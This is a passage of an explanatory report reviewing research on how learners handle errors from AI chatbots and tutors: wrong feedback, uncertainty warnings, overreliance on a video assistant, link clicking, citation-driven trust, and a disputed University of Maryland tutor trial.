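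Learners whose feedback was all accurate gained significantly more than those who got no feedback, and so did learners whose feedback was all wrong. Learners with errors in half of their feedback showed no significant gain. Those whose feedback was always wrong spent more time on the problems and were more confused than those who got none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners detected the errors and so thought harder about the feedback.

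This could also explain the poor result in the half-wrong group. People who get a mixture of right and wrong feedback have to judge each piece separately, whereas they can learn to argue with all of it if they find that every piece is wrong. Nobody has tested that explanation, and with about 63 people in each group, the odd pattern could partly be due to chance.

The two studies made different comparisons, which removes much of the conflict:

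| | Li and colleagues (2025) | Steinbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the errors were | A chatbot's answers about statistics | Feedback on maths problems |
| Comparison group | A chatbot without errors | No feedback |
| Outcome | Accuracy on practice problems | Improvement from first test to second |
| Result | 25–30% against 60–66% | More improvement when all feedback was wrong than with none |

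Wrong feedback can be better than no feedback and still much worse than correct feedback. Learners normally get feedback after trying a problem, so they can compare it with their own answer, whereas a learner who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar idea has no answer to compare. In both studies, people who already knew more about the subject coped better in some way. In the maths trial, they were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate, though prior knowledge made no detectable difference to how much they gained.

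A course tutor is more like the statistics chatbot, because students use it for material they don't yet understand. Its errors are also relatively rare, so students have little reason to become suspicious. Students using a working tutor are therefore least like the group whose feedback was always wrong.

The trial's summary contradicts itself on whether learners found wrong feedback useful. According to one sentence, the group that received only wrong feedback rated it as more useful than the other two feedback groups rated theirs. According to another, perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The second version fits the researchers' argument that impressions are a poor guide to learning, but that isn't enough to show it is correct.

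### Shorter answers and constant warnings

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) then tested two changes to their chatbot's style, reported in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but did not lead them to use other resources more. That makes sense, because a reader can find a flaw in reasoning by reading the answer carefully, and the flaw is easier to spot in a short answer. But Claim D, the false report that the lecturer recommends confidence intervals, is an invented fact. It is only eight words long and contains no faulty logic, so a student would have to look it up or ask.

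The second change made the chatbot express uncertainty in every answer. Learners then adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every answer has a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 100 percent, so it doesn't help learners decide which answers to doubt. They can act on it only by relying on the chatbot less. Li and colleagues conclude that warnings need to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need another way to stay engaged.

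A much larger experiment had a similar result. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions about national issues, such as inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw coloured highlighting that marked either only low-confidence text or both high- and low-confidence text. Both versions reduced trust compared with no highlighting, even the one that also marked high-confidence text. People who saw highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the answers, whereas a designer would hope that a warning makes them look more closely.

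The highlighting marked particular passages, but Li and Aral asked participants how much they trusted the whole response, so the results don't show whether people got better at telling its reliable parts from its doubtful ones. A tutor that checks each claim could attach a warning only to the claims that fail the check, but neither experiment tested that.

### Checking an answer against a video

A student has to decide that a lecture is worth watching before she can compare an answer with it. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) measured how people make this decision when they can ask an AI assistant instead. The videos were news and history clips of at most five minutes, not lectures, and covered the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible.

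The 917 participants, all from the United States or Britain, answered 8,253 questions over three rounds. Each round had three questions and three videos that contained the answers, and participants could watch as much or as little as they wanted. Some people had only the videos. Others also had an assistant, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the same videos. For some of these people, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, as instructed, gave plausible but wrong answers in the third. They did not know about the change.

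The researchers counted a segment as watched if the participant had played more than half of the stretch that contained the answer. For the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes, the published figures imply roughly these accuracy rates:

| | Watched the segment | Didn't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Assistant giving correct answers | 93% | 85% |
| Assistant giving wrong answers | 81% | 17% |

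The bottom right figure comes from subtracting reported differences, and Møller and colleagues put this group's accuracy at around 20 percent for both long and short videos. People who skipped the video did nearly as well as those who watched it when the assistant was right. But when it was wrong, they did far worse than people who had neither the video nor the assistant, some of whom presumably knew or guessed the answer.

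In the round with wrong answers, participants had not watched the relevant segment for 45 percent of the questions about short videos and 60 percent of those about longer ones. At that rate, overall accuracy for the longer videos would be about 43 percent. Participants also relied on the assistant more with practice. From the first round to the third, the share of questions for which they went straight to the assistant without watching the segment rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for longer ones.

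Some participants became suspicious of the deceptive assistant. When using it, participants asked it and then checked the video for 15.7 percent of the questions about short clips and 13.8 percent of those about longer ones, compared with 7.9 and 9.9 percent with a helpful assistant. However, their average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none. A student this sure of a wrong answer would have little reason to go back to the lecture.

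People chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful in general, and the comparison can't show how much watching alone would have helped the others. The assistant also gave wrong answers more than 90 percent of the time in the deceptive round, far more often than a usable tutor would. The experiment therefore shows how an error can affect people after a period of good answers, but it doesn't estimate how often students would be misled.

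Students might check lectures more or less often than the crowdworkers checked these videos. Crowdworkers on a 20-minute task have little reason to care about the Olympic rings, while a student with an exam coming may care a lot about the lecture material. But a lecture is at least ten times as long as these videos, and participants already skipped clips of a few minutes more often than clips under a minute. A link that opens the recording at 12:40 reduces checking to about half a minute. Møller and colleagues did not compare answers with and without such links, so their study doesn't show how many more people would check with them.

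### Opening links

People often ignore links even when an answer includes them. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from ChatGPT with learning from web searches in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants researched a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used ChatGPT developed shallower knowledge, even when both groups saw the same facts. Melumad and Yun attribute this to ready-made summaries, which save people the work of finding sources and fitting them together.

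In one of the experiments, ChatGPT's answers included links to the original sources. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants clicked on at least one link, and the results were the same as without links. If an answer had contained a wrong claim, about three quarters of the participants could not have discovered it from the linked sources because they opened none of them.

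These people were looking for gardening tips and had no particular reason to doubt them. Students checking a definition before an exam might click more often, or less often if they're short of time. Click logs from AI tutors used in real courses would be better evidence, but published ones are hard to find.

Even a detailed log would need careful interpretation. A student may open a link to hear the explanation again, not to check the answer, or ignore it because she attended the lecture and remembers what the lecturer said. To estimate how often students find errors through links, developers would have to know which answers were unsupported, whether students played the relevant part of the recording, and what they believed afterwards.

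### Citations increase trust even when they are wrong

A link can affect people who never click on it. Li and Aral gave some participants AI answers with references and others the same answers without any. Some of the references were genuine, and others were broken or invented. References made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them, and invalid references had the same effect as valid ones.

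The experiment shows that bad references raised trust as much as good ones did. It doesn't show that people came to believe false statements, because the text of the answers was the same in each case. The increase in trust was greater among people without a college degree. It varied by topic and was statistically clear for only three of the nine questions, those about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI.

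References led participants to click more and spend more time on the results than participants whose AI answers had none. On average, though, this extra attention didn't make them trust invalid references less. People who trusted the AI more clicked more but spent less time on the content, which Li and Aral interpret as a possible sign of less critical reading.

A tutor that takes its links from stored passages can avoid most broken or invented references, but its remaining errors are harder to see because a link to the wrong half-minute of a lecture still works when someone clicks on it.

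Telling students that a tutor is grounded might also make them less careful. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025) describes NeuroBot TA as answering only the questions it can support with selected textbooks, slides and clinical guidelines. Li and Aral tested a similar reassurance by showing some participants Google's explanation of its AI search, including Google's claim that high-quality web results reduce hallucination. The explanation had no effect on trust on average, but it significantly increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. New students who read that a tutor uses only "vetted" sources could respond in the same way, though the experiment did not test a course tutor.

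### A course tutor and lower grades at Maryland

A tutor's effect on learning depends on more than its errors. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of the Virtual Study Assistant, a tutor at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and retrieved passages from materials that each instructor had selected, which could include lecture recordings, according to the university's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*. The blogger L O L G O P (2026) writes in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that the tutor's answers had citations and links to lecture timestamps.

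As Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports, Liu randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add the assistant to their classes. The researchers compared instructors who taught the same or similar courses. They measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' results vary. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor had these estimated effects:

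| Outcome | Effect of access |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Course page views | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 SD |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 SD |

If grades follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.37 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile, and a drop of 0.90 SD moves her to about the 18th. Across all the courses, the estimated effect on grades was smaller, at −0.29 SD, and was statistically significant only at P < 0.10, not the usual P < 0.05. The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives the 0.37 SD figure but not the smaller one. Students who were the first in their family to attend college had an estimated loss more than twice that of other students.

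Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have displaced other learning activities. Asking it for a deadline instead of opening the course page would be harmless, but participation also includes discussion posts, quizzes and assignments, which are harder to replace. In a survey, students who had used the tutor were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. Of 3,460 requests to the tutor, 73.8 percent were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3 percent were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work.

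### Why the grade result is hard to believe

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong. Only about 15 percent of students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. Most use came from one or two science and technology courses. Bartanen also objects to calling it tutoring, because the default setting gave direct answers and only two instructors ended the term with the mode that guides students towards an answer.

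A simple calculation shows why low use matters. Suppose the tutor affected only the students who used it. The average effect across everyone with access would then be the effect on users multiplied by the share who were users:

effect of access = share who used the tutor × effect on users

If 15 percent of students were users and the overall effect was −0.37 SD, the effect on users would have to be −0.37/0.15 = −2.5 SD, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent. The same calculation for participation gives −6 SD, which isn't credible. The share of users may have been different in the sections studied, but it would have to be several times higher for these effects to be plausible.

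So if the effects are real, most of them didn't come from using the tutor. In support of this, the university reported that the findings held even for students who had access and never used it. Perhaps the tutor's presence on the course site made AI seem acceptable, and students turned to ChatGPT or other outside tools. L O L G O P favours a similar explanation. Instructors may also have taught or graded differently once they had the tutor.

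Differences between the instructors could also be responsible. The trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and the instructors set the grades. If a few of the stricter graders were in the tutor group, grades there would be lower even if the tutor had no effect. Random assignment and comparisons within the same course reduce this risk but don't eliminate it with so few instructors. An instructor who set fewer online quizzes could also lower recorded participation, even if students worked just as hard.

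Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who is also one of the paper's authors, told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study produced no clear findings. The university has put off making the tutor more widely available.

### What the trials can show about grounding

The Maryland trial can't show whether unsupported claims harmed anyone. Every section had either this tutor or no tutor, so the trial couldn't compare it with a version whose answers were better or worse grounded. About 85 percent of the students with access never received an answer from the tutor, so it couldn't have taught them anything false. The trial does show that most of a class may ignore a tutor even after the instructor supplies the lectures and connects the tutor to them, and timestamped links can't help students who don't use it.

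Other trials have had different results. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a RAG tutor in an introductory marketing course and found no significant differences in interest, self-efficacy or academic performance. How often students used the tutor made no difference to these outcomes either.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam, with payment for good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after first reading alone, and some could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. As the title indicates, the tutor did not replace reading, whereas Liu and colleagues suspect that one did at Maryland. The settings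 were very different, since Fischer, Rau and Rilke studied a single exam with money at stake, while the Maryland study covered a whole semester in which most students did not use the tutor.

None of these trials compared the same tutor with and without a grounding check. Such a trial would need to be large. Suppose a check reduces the share of answers with a harmful error from 10 to 5 percent, and each error lowers a student's accuracy on the related problems by 35 percentage points, about the gap in the statistics study. The average benefit is then

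0.05 × 35 = 1.75 percentage points

If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected difference of 1.75 points is 0.09 SD. A trial that assigned students individually would need about 2,000 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and one that assigned whole classes, as Maryland's did, would need more. A smaller trial could be enough if it tested students only on the topics where the unchecked tutor had made an error, because the expected difference on those topics is 35 points.
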